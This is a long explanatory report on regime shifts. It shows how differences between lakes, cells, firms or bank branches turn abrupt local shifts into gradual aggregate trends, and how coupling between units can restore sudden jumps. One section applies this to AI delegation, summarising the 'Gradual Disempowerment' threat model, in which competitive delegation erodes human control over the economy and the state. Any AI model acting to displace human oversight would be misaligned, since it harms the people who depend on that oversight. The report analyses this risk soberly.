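# How Differences Between Places and Sectors Turn Abrupt Local Shifts into Gradual Aggregate Change

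## What is a regime shift, and what can an average hide?

Suppose a region has a hundred shallow lakes, and each turns from clear to murky within a single year. Two lakes turn in one year, three in the next, one the year after, and so on for about fifty years. A plot of the region's average clarity then shows a steady decline over decades, even though each lake changed abruptly.

Ecologists call the change in each lake a regime shift, meaning a large, fast and lasting change from one state to another. "Fast" is relative to whatever drives the change. Scheffer and Carpenter (2003), in *Catastrophic regime shifts in ecosystems*, count the loss of the Sahara's vegetation 5,000 to 6,000 years ago as fast even if it took a century, because the change in the Earth's orbit that drove it was much slower. *Catastrophic shifts in ecosystems* (2001) lists sudden shifts under gradual pressure in coral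 reefs, oceans and forests as well as in lakes and arid lands.

A few terms help extend the lake example to other fields. A unit is the smallest thing that shifts as a whole, such as a lake, a patch of forest, a firm or an office. The driver is the outside pressure that pushes units toward a shift, such as the nutrient load reaching a lake. Each unit has a threshold, the level of the driver at which it shifts. The aggregate is the sum or average of some quantity over many units, such as the mean clarity of a region's lakes. Heterogeneity means differences between units, chiefly in their thresholds, and it is why a hundred lakes under the same rising nutrient load shift in different years.

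### Two stable states under the same conditions

*Alternative Attractors of Shallow Lakes* (Scheffer, 2001) describes feedbacks that keep a lake either clear or murky, which is why added phosphorus can make it switch abruptly instead of getting gradually murkier. In a clear lake, underwater plants keep the sediment in place, take up nutrients and shelter the tiny animals that eat algae. In a murky lake, too little light reaches the bottom for plants to grow, so waves and fish stir up the bare sediment, and fish eat the unsheltered algae-eaters. States that can each persist under the same outside conditions are called alternative stable states.

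The standard model needs only one variable. Bastiaansen, Dijkstra and von der Heydt (2021), in *Partial tipping in a spatially heterogeneous world*, use it as their starting point:

dy/dt = y − y³ + m

Here y is the murkiness of a lake, negative when the lake is clear and positive when it is murky, and m is the driver, measured from a midpoint. The left side of the equation is the speed at which murkiness changes. On the right, the term y is the feedback that makes a somewhat murky lake murkier and a somewhat clear lake clearer. The term −y³ opposes this feedback and outweighs it at extreme values. The driver m pushes the lake toward murkiness whatever its present condition.

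A lake is at rest when the right side equals zero. With m = 0 this happens at y = −1 (clear), y = 0 and y = +1 (murky). The state at y = 0 is unstable, because even the smallest displacement from it grows. It matters only as the border between the two stable states. Lakes below it drift to the clear state, and lakes above it drift to the murky one.

The lake is at rest when m = y³ − y. On the clear side, this expression reaches its maximum where its slope, 3y² − 1, is zero. That happens at y = −1/√3, about −0.577, where m equals √(4/27), or about 0.385. As the driver m rises slowly from zero to that level, y increases gradually from −1 to −0.577, and the lake still counts as clear. Above that level no clear state exists, and y jumps to about +1.155. The return mirrors this, with the lake staying murky as m falls past 0.385 and zero, until the murky state disappears at −0.385 and y drops to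 about −1.155.

Both states therefore exist for every m between −0.385 and +0.385, the limits that *Complex networks of interacting stochastic tipping elements* (2021) also gives for the model. Mathematicians call these limits fold points, or saddle-node bifurcations. Between them, the system's state depends on its history, which is called hysteresis. The system shifts back only when the driver falls well below the level that caused the shift. Much more detailed models also show hysteresis. In the lake model PCLake, which *Mowing Submerged Macrophytes in Shallow Lakes with Alternative Stable States* uses to study the cutting of water plants, a clear lake turns murky at a much higher nutrient load than the load at which a murky lake clears.

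Something else changes on the way to the fold, and it is easy to miss because the lake itself hardly looks different. After a small disturbance a clear lake returns to its resting state. The closer the driver comes to the fold, the weaker the pull back and the longer the return takes, until at the fold itself there is no pull left. This is critical slowing down. The border with the murky state also moves closer, so that a smaller push is enough to carry the lake across. For the clear state, the equation gives these values (time is in the model's own units):

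| Driver m | Clear state y | Push needed to cross the border | Recovery time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −1.00 | 1.00 | 0.5 |
| 0.30 | −0.79 | 0.45 | 1.2 |
| 0.38 | −0.63 | 0.11 | 5.3 |

Most attempts to predict a shift rely on slowing down, but slowing down does not prove that a shift is coming. *Early Warning Signals in Ecological Time-Series* (Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes, 2026) points out that the same symptoms can come before changes that are not catastrophic.

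Some shifts also happen without a slow approach to the border. *Tipping points in complex ecological systems* (Hastings, Petrovskii and colleagues, 2026) describes how random fluctuations or a single large shock can carry a system over the border, and how a driver can change too quickly for the system to keep up. The Caribbean coral reefs are probably an example of a shock. According to Scheffer and Carpenter, nutrients from the land favoured algae for years, and fishing removed the fish that ate the algae, but sea urchins took over the grazing. When a disease struck the urchins, algae overgrew most of the reefs. None of the research teams that had studied the reefs for decades had foreseen it.

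### A switch, and a switch that resists being reversed

A system can respond very sharply to its driver and still have only one stable state at each level of that driver. An abrupt change is therefore not always a sign of alternative stable states, though it is commonly mistaken for one.

Without the feedback term, the equation becomes dy/dt = −y³ + m, and its only resting state is the cube root of m. That curve is extremely steep near zero. As m moves from −0.05 to +0.05, y rises from about −0.37 to +0.37, which would look like a switch in a time series. But if m returns to −0.05, y falls back to about −0.37 along the same path. With the feedback term, a lake that had crossed to the murky side would stay there when m returned to −0.05.

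Scheffer and Carpenter compare such a threshold response with a smooth one and a hysteretic one, and add that the same kind of system can respond in different ways. For example, a lake's response to nutrients may depend on its depth. They also warn that a jump in the data may result from a jump in the driver. Even a visible lag in recovery is weak evidence of a hysteretic response, because any system that reacts slowly compared with its driver will follow different paths as the driver rises and falls.

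In *Early warning signals have limited applicability to empirical lake data*, O'Brien, Deb and colleagues (2023) call a shift a "critical transition" only if it is abrupt, depends on positive feedback, follows a gradual change in the driver, leaves the data clustered around two separate values, and shows hysteresis. A sharp threshold response can meet all these criteria except hysteresis. They applied statistical versions of some of these tests to plankton records from nine lakes and found critical transitions in four. In each of those four lakes, only one of the two groups they examined (plant plankton or animal plankton) had a critical transition.

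Shallow lakes are the textbook case of alternative stable states, but this is disputed. Davidson, Sayer and colleagues (2023), in *Bimodality and alternative equilibria do not help explain long-term patterns*, compared nutrients with the green pigment of algae in 902 shallow lakes in Denmark and the north-eastern United States. They first simulated lakes with and without two stable states. In the simulations with two states, averaging each lake over several years made the two clusters stand out more clearly. In the 99 real lakes with enough data, nutrients explained about 71 percent of the variation in the pigment in single years and 84 percent in five-year means, with no sign of two clusters. The hundred lakes at the start are best taken as an illustration of a mechanism. How often real lakes behave that way is an open question, but it is probably less often than ecologists once assumed.

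Unlike averaging one lake over time, averaging over many units smooths both sharp and hysteretic responses. As the nutrient load rises, a hundred lakes with steep but reversible responses can produce the same gentle regional curve as a hundred lakes with alternative stable states, provided that their thresholds are spread out in the same way. Scheffer and Carpenter mention forests in a drying climate, where trees disappear first from dry sites and survive much longer on moist and fertile ones. Someone who has only the regional curve for the years of rising pressure cannot tell whether individual sites switched abruptly or changed gradually, or whether the sites that switched would switch back if the pressure fell.

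### Why the question arises for AI

Delegation to AI means letting an AI system carry out a task or make a decision that a person would otherwise have handled. In *Gradual Disempowerment*, Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) fear that with enough delegation, people could lose their influence over the economy, culture and the state, even if no AI system ever seizes power. They argue that as AI systems become better and faster at decisions about investment or supply chains, firms that insist on strict human oversight fall behind competitors that give it up, and states face similar pressure from their rivals. They also argue that institutions serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because institutions have needed human labour and thinking. If that need disappears, institutions lose much of their reason to consider people's interests, and the loss of influence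 in one sphere then spreads to others through money and political power.

This picture is contested. *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), a critique of such gradual scenarios, observes that they assume uninterrupted technological progress. Even if that assumption holds, the word "gradual" only contrasts the change with a sudden takeover of the whole world, and leaves open how the change looks in any one office.

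If the share of a country's loan decisions made by AI systems rises by two percentage points a year, every bank branch could be handing over slightly more each year. Or, each year, two branches in every hundred could be handing over nearly all their decisions within a few months while the others change nothing. The national figure is the same in both cases. The difference matters a great deal to loan applicants, because in the first case some human judgement remains at every branch, while in the second a growing number of branches have almost none. It also matters to anyone hoping to intervene, because a branch halfway through a handover still employs people who know how to assess a loan.

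Kulveit and colleagues propose aggregate measures such as AI's share of national income and the fraction of major corporate decisions that AI systems primarily make. Their open research questions include identifying the "key thresholds or tipping points" beyond which human influence is critically weakened. They do not claim to know where these lie or whether a national figure would reveal them. Fujimoto and Benz (2026), in *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks*, also ask for such thresholds for military systems. They worry that small losses of control may escape notice until people have given up their authority, and they note that the concept still lacks a formal definition.

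The distinction between a switch and a switch that resists reversal also applies to AI delegation. A firm that hands its purchasing to an AI system because the system is cheap, and takes the work back when the price rises, has made a sharp but reversible switch. The switch is harder to reverse if the firm has meanwhile dismissed its buyers and rebuilt its procedures around the system. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) warns that extensive delegation may reduce human influence if dependence grows and practical ways to contest or replace the systems disappear. A high level of delegation is therefore not in itself a collapse of human control.

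No one has demonstrated a tipping point in delegation to AI, either in a single office or in a whole country, and so far there are only models. *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026) models one learner whose skill grows with practice and decays without it, and who delegates a larger fraction of tasks whenever the AI system does better than the learner working alone. If the fraction is fixed, the learner's skill settles at one level, but if it adapts, there are two stable outcomes, one with high skill and no delegation and the other with full delegation and only minimal skill. With the default settings, a learner who starts out exactly as skilled as the AI system ends up skilled if less than a third of the tasks are delegated at first, and dependent if more are. Huang and Vishnoi present the model as qualitative and have not calibrated it to human behaviour.

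*The enrichment paradox* (Park, Kim and Han, 2026) simulates many people at once, with human and AI capability each measured on a scale from 0 to 1. Average human capability stays above 0.80 as long as AI capability is below 0.80, then falls to 0.59 when AI capability reaches 0.85 and to 0.16 when it reaches 0.90. The average of 0.59 may itself combine people who kept their skills with people who lost them. The model's rates of forgetting come from four fields, including aviation and satellite navigation, with a single measured decline in each. The longer data series consists of school mathematics scores in 15 countries from 2003 to 2022, with internet adoption used as a proxy for delegation. Skills decline in several of these records, but none contains a sudden collapse.

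## How do many sharp local shifts add up to a smooth trend?

Suppose that no unit affects any other, that all units face the same driver F, and that each one switches as soon as the rising driver passes its own threshold. A unit counts as 0 before it switches and as 1 afterwards. At any level of F, the units that have switched are exactly those whose thresholds lie at or below F. The share that has switched is therefore

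S(F) = (number of units with thresholds ≤ F) / (number of units) = G(F)

where G is the cumulative distribution of the thresholds, meaning the fraction of them that lie at or below a given value. With many units, the slope of this curve is g(F), the density of thresholds at F, or how tightly the thresholds are packed around that level of the driver. The abruptness of the individual switches does not enter the formula at all.

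If thresholds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10, their density peaks at the mean, at 1/(10√(2π)), or about 0.04. The aggregate therefore rises by at most about 4 percentage points when F rises by 1, even though every unit goes straight from 0 to 100 percent at its threshold.

| Driver F | Share switched | Percentage points gained per rise of 1 in F |
|---|---|---|
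| 20 | 0.1% | 0.04 |
| 30 | 2.3% | 0.5 |
| 40 | 15.9% | 2.4 |
| 50 | 50.0% | 4.0 |
| 60 | 84.1% | 2.4 |
| 70 | 97.7% | 0.5 |
| 80 | 99.9% | 0.04 |

The steepest slope doubles to 8 points with a standard deviation of 5 and rises to 40 points with a standard deviation of 1. With no spread, every unit switches at 50 and the aggregate jumps from 0 to 100 percent.

Real units never shift perfectly sharply, but this has little effect on the aggregate. If each unit follows an S-shaped cumulative normal curve of width w centred on its threshold, the aggregate follows a cumulative normal curve of width √(σ² + w²), where σ is the standard deviation of the thresholds. If σ is 10 and w is 1, the combined width is 10.05 and the steepest slope falls from 3.99 to 3.97 points, a difference too small to notice in a real data series.

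Van Nes and Scheffer (2005), in *Implications of spatial heterogeneity for regime shifts in ecosystems*, tested the idea in three ecosystem models with alternative stable states. They ran each model on a one-dimensional lattice, a row of patches that differed in some local condition such as soil fertility or water level, and slowly changed an overall pressure such as rainfall or nutrient load. When next to nothing moved between patches, each patch shifted at its own level of that pressure. The system as a whole responded gradually, and they describe its response as the average of many asynchronous small shifts. (Movement between patches can bring the sudden collapse back, and even without it the patches do not return by the path they took.)

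*Spatial early warning signals for impending regime shifts* (Nijp, Temme and colleagues, 2019) describes one of the models, which deals with the effect of grazing on plant growth. Another model covers competition between floating and underwater plants in a lake. The underwater plants are better at taking up scarce nutrients, but the floating plants can shade them out. *Effects of initial vegetation heterogeneity on competition of submersed and floating macrophytes* (Xu and DeAngelis, 2024) solves the version without space and finds that either outcome is possible between about 0.8 and 1.35 milligrams of nitrogen per litre. Above 1.35, only the floating plants persist. Van Nes and Scheffer varied the water depth from place to place, either along a smooth gradient or at random.

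The paper calls the result for isolated patches straightforward, and it does follow almost directly from the assumptions. The simulations show that the result also holds in models where plants grow, compete and die, which the formula cannot show. They are not evidence of how widely thresholds differ in any real lake or grassland.

Thresholds can also differ between places that are physically identical. Xu and DeAngelis kept the depth the same everywhere and varied only the mix of plants that first colonised the water. Floating plants took over above 0.82 milligrams when they started with a hundred times as much floating as underwater vegetation, above 1.13 with twice as much, above 1.26 with equal amounts, and above 1.35 with a hundredth as much. If a storm stripped the plants from a set of isolated ponds with the same depth and shape, and they grew back in different proportions, the share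 of ponds with floating plants could rise gradually from low nutrient levels to high.

### Why the pace of the driver matters

The curve S(F) relates the aggregate to the driver, but people usually see the aggregate plotted against time. The speed of the trend is the density of thresholds multiplied by the speed of the driver:

dS/dt = g(F) × dF/dt

If F rises by 1 a year in the example above, the share of units that have switched never grows by more than about 4 percentage points a year, and it takes four decades to climb from 2 to 98 percent. With the same units and thresholds, if F rises from 40 to 60 within one year, 68 percent of the units switch in that year.

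Heterogeneity smooths a trend only if the thresholds cover a much wider range than the driver, F, crosses between one observation and the next. If the thresholds span 10 units and F rises by 1 a year, F takes ten years to cross them all, and yearly figures trace a smooth curve. If F rises by 20 a year, it crosses them in six months, and yearly figures show what looks like a collapse.

Drivers often move in steps. A drought, a new law or a sudden price cut can push F past many thresholds at once, and the units will then switch together without having influenced one another. We also cannot infer how the driver moved from a sequence of separate shifts alone. Hastings and colleagues show that a steady rise in the driver, random fluctuations and a series of abrupt steps can all produce the same sequence.

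A trend can also be smooth because each unit changes slowly. If a nutrient spill pushes a hundred lakes past their thresholds on the same day, but each lake takes five years to turn murky, the region's average water clarity declines over five years, even if the lakes are identical.

### When the aggregate jumps although no unit affects another

The curve in the example is smooth only because there are many units. Suppose again that F rises by 1 a year and has reached the steepest part of the curve. Out of 10,000 units, about 400 switch in a year, give or take 20. Out of 100 units, about 4 switch, give or take 2, and the trend looks ragged. With ten units, none switches in about two years out of three, and each switch moves the aggregate by 10 points.

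Having many units does not make the aggregate trend smooth if one unit is much bigger than the rest. Suppose one bank handles 30 percent of a country's loans and a thousand small banks share the remainder equally. When the big bank hands its loan decisions to an AI system, the national share of loans decided by AI jumps by 30 percentage points, however widely the banks' thresholds differ. A standard measure of this divides 1 by the sum of the squares of the units' shares, which gives the number of equal-sized units with the same degree of concentration. For these 1,001 banks, the answer is about 11.

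Thresholds may also cluster. If half lie around 40 and half around 60, each group with a standard deviation of 1, the overall mean is still 50 and the overall standard deviation is still about 10, as in the first example. But the aggregate now climbs in two steps, at up to 20 points for each rise of 1 in F, and barely moves between them. The overall standard deviation is therefore not enough to predict a smooth trend, because the aggregate's speed depends on how many thresholds lie just ahead of the driver. Clusters are likely wherever units have something in common. For instance, offices that must all meet the same legal standard of accuracy might all become able to use an AI system at the same level of capability.

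### Why the aggregate curve cannot settle what the units did

A smooth regional curve cannot show whether individual lakes switched abruptly, because its width, √(σ² + w²), combines the spread of the lakes' thresholds (σ) with the width of each lake's own change (w). The combined width is 10 if every lake switches perfectly sharply and the thresholds have a standard deviation of 10. It is also 10 if the lakes are identical and each changes gradually with a width of 10, or if σ is 8 and w is 6. The three aggregate curves are the same at every level of F, so telling these cases apart requires data on individual lakes, and a longer aggregate record or a better statistical method would not help.

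Cell biologists have the same difficulty, but they can measure individual cells as well as the average. In *Multistable and multistep dynamics in neutrophil differentiation*, Chang, Oh and colleagues (2006) used a chemical to turn immature human blood cells into a type of white blood cell, and tracked a protein that appears on the surface of mature cells. The protein level in the whole sample rose gradually over seven days. But when they measured cells one by one, the cells fell into two groups, one with little of the protein and one with a lot. The high group grew as the low group shrank, and the two were about equal in size on the third day.

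The differences between cells were also consistent with switching. The ratio between the upper and lower quartiles rose from 5.0 on the first day to 11.3 on the fifth, then fell to 3.9 on the seventh. If a share p of the units has gone from 0 to 1, the variance between units is p(1 − p), which is largest when half have switched and zero when none or all have. If every cell had changed gradually and at the same pace, the whole group would have moved along the scale without spreading out.

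*Stat5 Signaling Specifies Basal versus Stress Erythropoietic Responses* studies how young red blood cells respond to a hormone. It uses hypothetical cells to show that cells that are either on or off produce the same population curve as cells that respond in proportion to the dose, if the on-off cells differ enough in the dose they need to turn on.

Chang and colleagues also found that fixed differences in thresholds are not the only possible source of a smooth average. After a week of treatment, they separated out the cells that had not switched and treated them again. These cells were "primed", meaning readier to mature than cells never exposed to the chemical. Higher thresholds alone should have made them switch more slowly than fresh cells, and if chance alone had decided which cells switched early, they should have switched at the same speed. The cells had already changed in some way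 that measuring the one protein did not reveal. Data on single units can therefore still be misleading if they cover only one aspect of each unit.

When people discover a rule suddenly but at different moments, the group's average performance can improve gradually. *One Giant Leap for Categorizers* recalls the psychologist William Estes's warning that an infinite variety of individual learning curves can lie behind one mean curve. According to *Slow or sudden*, a review of research on animal learning, objections to averaged curves go back to the 1930s, yet averaging still obscures how quickly many animals go from novice to expert. In research on human memory, *Revisiting Hebb* notes that recall of a repeated list improves gradually in the averaged data of almost every experiment. Psychologists have inferred from this that learning is gradual, but averaged data can't establish that.

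*Rapid learning dynamics in individual honeybees during classical conditioning* reports that most of the bees that responded at all did so after a single training trial, although the group average took at least three trials to reach its final level. The average combined how many bees ever learned, when each first responded, and whether it kept responding. Figures on AI adoption could combine the same things. If the share of firms using AI rises by 4 points in a year, 4 percent of firms may have started using it, or 10 percent may have started and 6 percent stopped.

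Several snapshots of the whole distribution, like those Chang and colleagues had, are often enough to show whether units switch abruptly or change gradually. Identifying which units switched, and whether they stayed switched, requires following the same units over time. Researchers can then align the records at each unit's moment of change and average them. But any noisy series has a largest jump, so aligning many series at their largest jumps will produce a sharp step even if every unit changed gradually. Researchers therefore need to compare the result with simulated units that change gradually and have the same amount of noise.

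Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026) show how far such a check can go with real data. For *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, they had experienced workers rate AI answers to more than 12,000 examples of text-based work tasks. An answer counted as a success if the rater thought a manager would accept it without edits. The study measures capability, which probably drives delegation, but it does not measure delegation itself. In the "crashing waves" pattern, success falls steeply as tasks get longer, so a modest improvement in AI turns near-certain failure into near-certain success for tasks of a given length. In the "rising tide" pattern, success varies little with task length and improves for tasks of all lengths together.

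The study found a rising tide, meaning that success rates fell only gradually as tasks got longer. A task that takes a person ten times as long had a success rate only about 6.6 percentage points lower, starting from the average of 60 percent. But the curve for all tasks together would also be flat if each kind of task had its own sharp limit and those limits differed widely. Breaking the results down by job family, a broad group of occupations, partly tests this possibility. In roughly half of the families the drop was between 3.5 and 9.7 points, and in the others it was statistically indistinguishable from zero, so none showed a steep curve.

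This is good evidence against a sudden wave across a whole job family, but much weaker evidence about single tasks. Each example went to only five of the study's 41 AI models, too few to show in detail whether success at that task rose gradually or jumped. Mertens and colleagues conclude that individual workers are less likely to be taken by surprise. That holds for workers whose jobs contain a broad mix of tasks, but someone whose job consists of two or three tasks could still see AI go from useless to adequate within one generation of models, while the overall curve rose by a few points. The same reasoning may help explain why earlier tests on software and research tasks found a steep curve. Similar tasks probably have similar limits, and limits that lie close together produce a steep curve even if each task behaves like those in the larger study.

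Even a complete record of every unit would not show whether the units influenced one another. Hastings and colleagues describe units that lie along an environmental gradient, such as sites from cool to warm, with thresholds in the same order. As the climate warms, neighbouring sites tip one after another, which looks like a row of falling dominoes. They call this "quasi-cascading" because it can happen even when no site affects the next.

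## When does influence between units make the whole shift at once?

The report has so far assumed that units don't affect each other. But seeds, water and algae move between neighbouring patches of habitat, and firms watch what their competitors do. Coupling, the influence of one unit's state on another's, can make units with very different thresholds shift together. Whether it does depends on how strong the coupling is compared with the differences between units, and on whether each unit responds to a few neighbours or to all the other units.

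### Coupling between neighbours

In van Nes and Scheffer's *Implications of spatial heterogeneity for regime shifts in ecosystems*, rows of patches responded gradually when almost nothing moved between patches. With dispersal, the response depended on how local conditions varied along the row. When conditions varied at random from patch to patch, the overall response tended to stay "surprisingly catastrophic". When they changed smoothly along the row, the overall response was gradual, although there was also a domino effect in which the first patch to shift caused its neighbours to shift.

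It is not obvious how dominoes can produce a gradual response. The explanation lies in what happens at the border between an area that has shifted and an area that has not. Bastiaansen, Dijkstra and von der Heydt (2022), in *Fragmented tipping in a spatially heterogeneous world*, study this border by adding exchange between neighbouring places to the one-variable model:

∂y/∂t = D ∂²y/∂x² + y − y³ + m

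If y is again the murkiness of a lake, it now depends on position x as well as time t. The new term raises murkiness where the water is clearer than the average of its immediate surroundings and lowers it where the water is murkier. D is the strength of this mixing.

Suppose the left half of a long lake is murky and the right half is clear. The driver m is the same everywhere and lies between −0.385 and +0.385, so both states can persist. Deep inside each half, neighbouring places are alike and mixing changes nothing. At the border, mixing creates a transition zone, called a front, which keeps its shape as it moves. Its direction depends on a quantity V, which the local part of the equation always reduces:

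V(y) = −y²/2 + y⁴/4 − my

A graph of V has two valleys, one at the clear state and one at the murky state. Faure Ragani and Bastiaansen (2026), in *Optimisation of tipping pathways in a spatially heterogeneous world*, derive the speed of the front, which for this lake is

c = [V(clear) − V(murky)] / ∫(dy/dx)² dx

The denominator is always positive, so the state with the deeper valley invades the other. At m = 0 the valleys are equally deep and the front stands still. This value of the driver is the Maxwell point. The murky state advances when the driver is above this point, and the clear state advances when it is below. The front's speed is proportional to the square root of D, so four times as much mixing makes it twice as fast.

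A lake that is clear throughout stays clear until the driver, m, passes 0.385. But if a large enough part of the lake is already murky, the rest turns murky at any m above zero. The whole lake can therefore shift long before m reaches the threshold of any single place.

Bel, Hagberg and Meron (2012), in *Gradual regime shifts in spatially extended ecosystems*, examine this possibility with a similar model, in which conditions are the same everywhere and a lower value of the driver means a harsher environment. A healthy state that covers the whole area collapses all at once only when the driver falls below −1.21. But if local disturbances such as fires, felling or overgrazing have already created some bare areas, these begin to grow and merge once the driver falls below −1.08. They spread more slowly the closer the driver is to −1.08. The average then declines gradually, although each place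 changes quickly when the edge of a bare area reaches it.

A collapse takes time to spread, so the aggregate can change smoothly even if every unit has the same threshold. This spread also makes the distance to the threshold a poor measure of safety. Van de Leemput, van Nes and Scheffer (2015), in *Resilience of Alternative States in Spatially Extended Ecosystems*, instead define resilience as the size of the area that a strong local disturbance must hit to trigger a shift.

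In dry landscapes, the healthy state is often a pattern of separate clumps of plants. In the model of Bel and colleagues, fronts between such a pattern and bare ground stand still over a range of conditions, from −1.353 to −1.266 in their example. They simulated repeated droughts that briefly pushed conditions out of this range. Each cycle removed one clump on either side of the bare area, and then the fronts stopped. Slower cycles removed two clumps on either side, and very fast cycles removed none. Average plant cover therefore falls in small steps with long pauses, and someone who measured it only every few years could easily mistake the steps for a steady decline.

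### Where fronts stop

If the local value of m varies from place to place, the front stops where that value is zero, provided that conditions beyond this point favour the old state. Mathematicians call such a front pinned. Bastiaansen and colleagues use the term fragmented tipping for a shift that takes over part of a connected system and then stops.

Because of pinning, a row of patches can have a domino effect and still respond gradually. Suppose that m rises evenly by a total of 2 from one end of the row to the other, and that mixing is weak. As the driver slowly rises everywhere, the most exposed patch shifts when its m reaches about 0.385. By then, all the patches with m between 0 and 0.385 have passed their Maxwell points, so the front spreads through them without any further rise in the driver. They make up 0.385/2, or about 19 percent, of the row. After that, the front advances only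 as the driver rises, so the other 81 percent shift gradually.

If m differed by less than 0.385 over the whole row, every place would have passed its Maxwell point by the time the first one shifted, and the entire row would shift at once. Stopping a front takes a somewhat larger difference, because a front has some width. In the examples of Bastiaansen and colleagues, tipping was fragmented when m varied smoothly over a total range of 1, but the whole system still tipped when the range was 0.5. In their model of a shallow lake, the effect of nutrients was 10 percent above average near the shore and 10 percent below it in the middle, and the clear lake still turned murky all at once.

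Larger differences can rule out a complete shift in one event. The same paper includes a simple climate model in which sunlight is strongest at the equator. An ice-covered Earth and an ice-free Earth never exist there under the same conditions, so any route from one to the other passes through a state with ice only near the poles. (Whether the planet as a whole has a tipping point is disputed.)

The paper also shows photographs of what may be real examples of two states side by side, such as the border between forest and savanna in Gabon and the edge of sea ice off Antarctica. A sharp border alone is weak evidence of this, because one can also form where conditions change so much that each side allows only one state.

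A front needs room. With D = 0.01 and a row of length 2, the change from clearly murky to clearly clear takes up about a fifth of the row. In a much shorter row, or with much stronger mixing, no front fits. An earlier version of the paper by Bastiaansen and colleagues derives what happens then. For a row of length 2L, measuring distance in units of L turns the mixing strength into D/L², so halving the length has the same effect as quadrupling the mixing. When D/L² is very large, mixing removes differences in murkiness almost immediately, and a single value of y describes the whole row. Averaging the equation over the row then removes the mixing term, since nothing crosses the ends, and leaves

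dy/dt = y − y³ + (mean of m)

This is the equation for a single lake, so the row has become one unit in the terms used here. It tips all at once when the mean of m passes 0.385, however widely the thresholds of its parts would differ in isolation.

The same averaging probably explains why van Nes and Scheffer's random rows still shifted catastrophically. If conditions vary sharply from one patch to the next, any stretch as wide as a front contains both good and bad patches, so the front has nowhere to stop. This is an extrapolation, because the theory of fronts that Bastiaansen and colleagues use assumes that conditions change only slightly over short distances.

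### Noise and local intervention

The models so far include no chance events except the disturbances their users add. In *Eluding catastrophic shifts*, Villa Martín, Bonachela and colleagues (2015) added random births and deaths to a model on a square grid with up to 1,024 places on each side. One of the model's two states is complete absence, such as a desert without plants. The driver is the growth rate of a sparse population, and lower values mean harsher conditions.

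With moderate noise the shift remained abrupt, but both states were possible only for growth rates between about −0.98 and −0.95. Without noise or space, the same equation allows both states between −1 and 0. Villa Martín and colleagues found that any one of three changes made the shift continuous: quadrupling the noise, cutting the mixing to a tenth, or varying the strength of the feedback between places.

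The continuous shift was more severe in one respect, because the population died out at growth rates where it would still have been alive in the abrupt version. It died out at a growth rate of about −0.71 with stronger noise and about −0.52 with weaker mixing.

Differences between places removed the jump here but not in van Nes and Scheffer's random rows. The two models differ in noise, in the number of dimensions and in which local property varies, so the results do not contradict each other. They show that random heterogeneity can affect coupled units differently from one model to another. Villa Martín and colleagues also warn that researchers have often reported jumps in such simulations that became continuous shifts on larger grids and in longer runs.

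Because a front responds only to local conditions, a small change in the right place can determine what happens to a whole system. Faure Ragani and Bastiaansen used a computer to search for the best places to reduce the pressure m in a one-dimensional system, with a limit on the average reduction across the system. In one case, m was 0.2 everywhere and half the system had already shifted. Without intervention, the front spread through the other half. An average reduction of 0.015 stopped it. That is enough to lower m from 0.2 to zero in only 7.5 percent of the system, but a narrow strip of lower pressure in the front's path can keep it from advancing.

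With a budget of 0.035, the front retreated slightly. The same budget restored the whole of another row, where conditions in some places already favoured the original state. The intervention only had to start the front moving back toward those places, and the front then travelled through them without further intervention.

Preventing the first shift took far more. In a row with the greatest pressure in the middle, the search raised the tipping point from −0.09 to 0.63. This required an average reduction of 0.3, applied to about 60 percent of the row. When the driver rose to 0.7, the same budget could no longer prevent all tipping, and the best plan was to let the middle collapse and pin the fronts at its edges. These results come from a very simple model without field data, and the calculation assumes that someone knows the local pressure everywhere. In practice, a manager would first have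 to find the front, which is impossible using only an average over the whole system.

### When everyone responds to the total

People often respond to how many others have already acted, whoever those others are. In *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978), the sociologist Mark Granovetter imagines a crowd of 100 people on the verge of a riot. Each person has a threshold, the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins. One person has a threshold of 0, another has a threshold of 1, and so on up to 99. The person with threshold 0 starts, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and eventually all 100 riot.

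Now suppose the person with threshold 1 has a threshold of 2 instead. The first person still riots, but nobody else will join a single rioter, so the riot ends with one participant. The average threshold has risen only from 49.5 to 49.51, so nobody could predict such different outcomes from the averages alone.

To combine this kind of influence with an outside driver, return to the units whose thresholds follow a normal distribution with a mean of 50 and a standard deviation of 10. Each unit now responds to F + Jp, where p is the share of units that have switched and J is the strength of the coupling. If J is 20, a unit that would switch on its own at F = 60 switches at F = 40 when all the others have switched. The share that has switched must satisfy

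p = Φ((F + Jp − 50)/10)

where Φ is the cumulative distribution of a standard normal variable. Because p appears on both sides, it is easier to ask which level of the driver goes with a given share. Let z be the number for which Φ(z) = p. Then

F = 50 + 10z − Jp

If p rises by a small amount, z rises by that amount divided by φ(z), the height of the normal curve at z. The slope of the aggregate is therefore

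dp/dF = 1 / (10/φ(z) − J)

The normal curve is highest at z = 0, where half the units have switched and φ is about 0.399, so 10/φ(z) has its smallest value there, about 25.07. If J is below this value, the slope is positive and finite everywhere, and the aggregate changes smoothly. If J is above it, the driver F would have to fall for p to rise gradually through its middle range. Because F is rising, the aggregate jumps across that range instead.

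| Coupling J | Driver F at the steepest point or jump | What the aggregate does there |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | rises by 4 points per unit of F |
| 10 | 45 | rises by 6.6 points per unit of F |
| 20 | 40 | rises by about 20 points per unit of F |
| 24 | 38 | rises by about 94 points per unit of F |
| 26 | 37.1 | jumps from 39% to 71% |
| 30 | 35.8 | jumps from 27% to 90% |
| 50 | 32.3 | jumps from 12% to nearly 100% |

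The rates in the upper rows hold only at the steepest point. More generally, the aggregate jumps if J is larger than about 2.5 times the standard deviation of normally distributed thresholds. Moderate coupling makes a trend steeper but not abrupt, and the switch from gradual to abrupt change occurs within a narrow range of J.

Bouchaud (2013), in *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena*, describes the process as a series of avalanches. When one unit switches, it raises the pressure on all the others, and some of them switch too. The average number it triggers directly is J multiplied by the density of thresholds just ahead of the driver. At the steepest point in the example, this number is 0.4 for J = 10 and 0.8 for J = 20. The newly switched units trigger others in the same way, so with J = 20 each unit that the driver switches leads to about four more switches in total. When the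 number reaches 1, an avalanche can run through a large part of the population. In Granovetter's crowd the number is exactly 1, because each rioter brings in one more.

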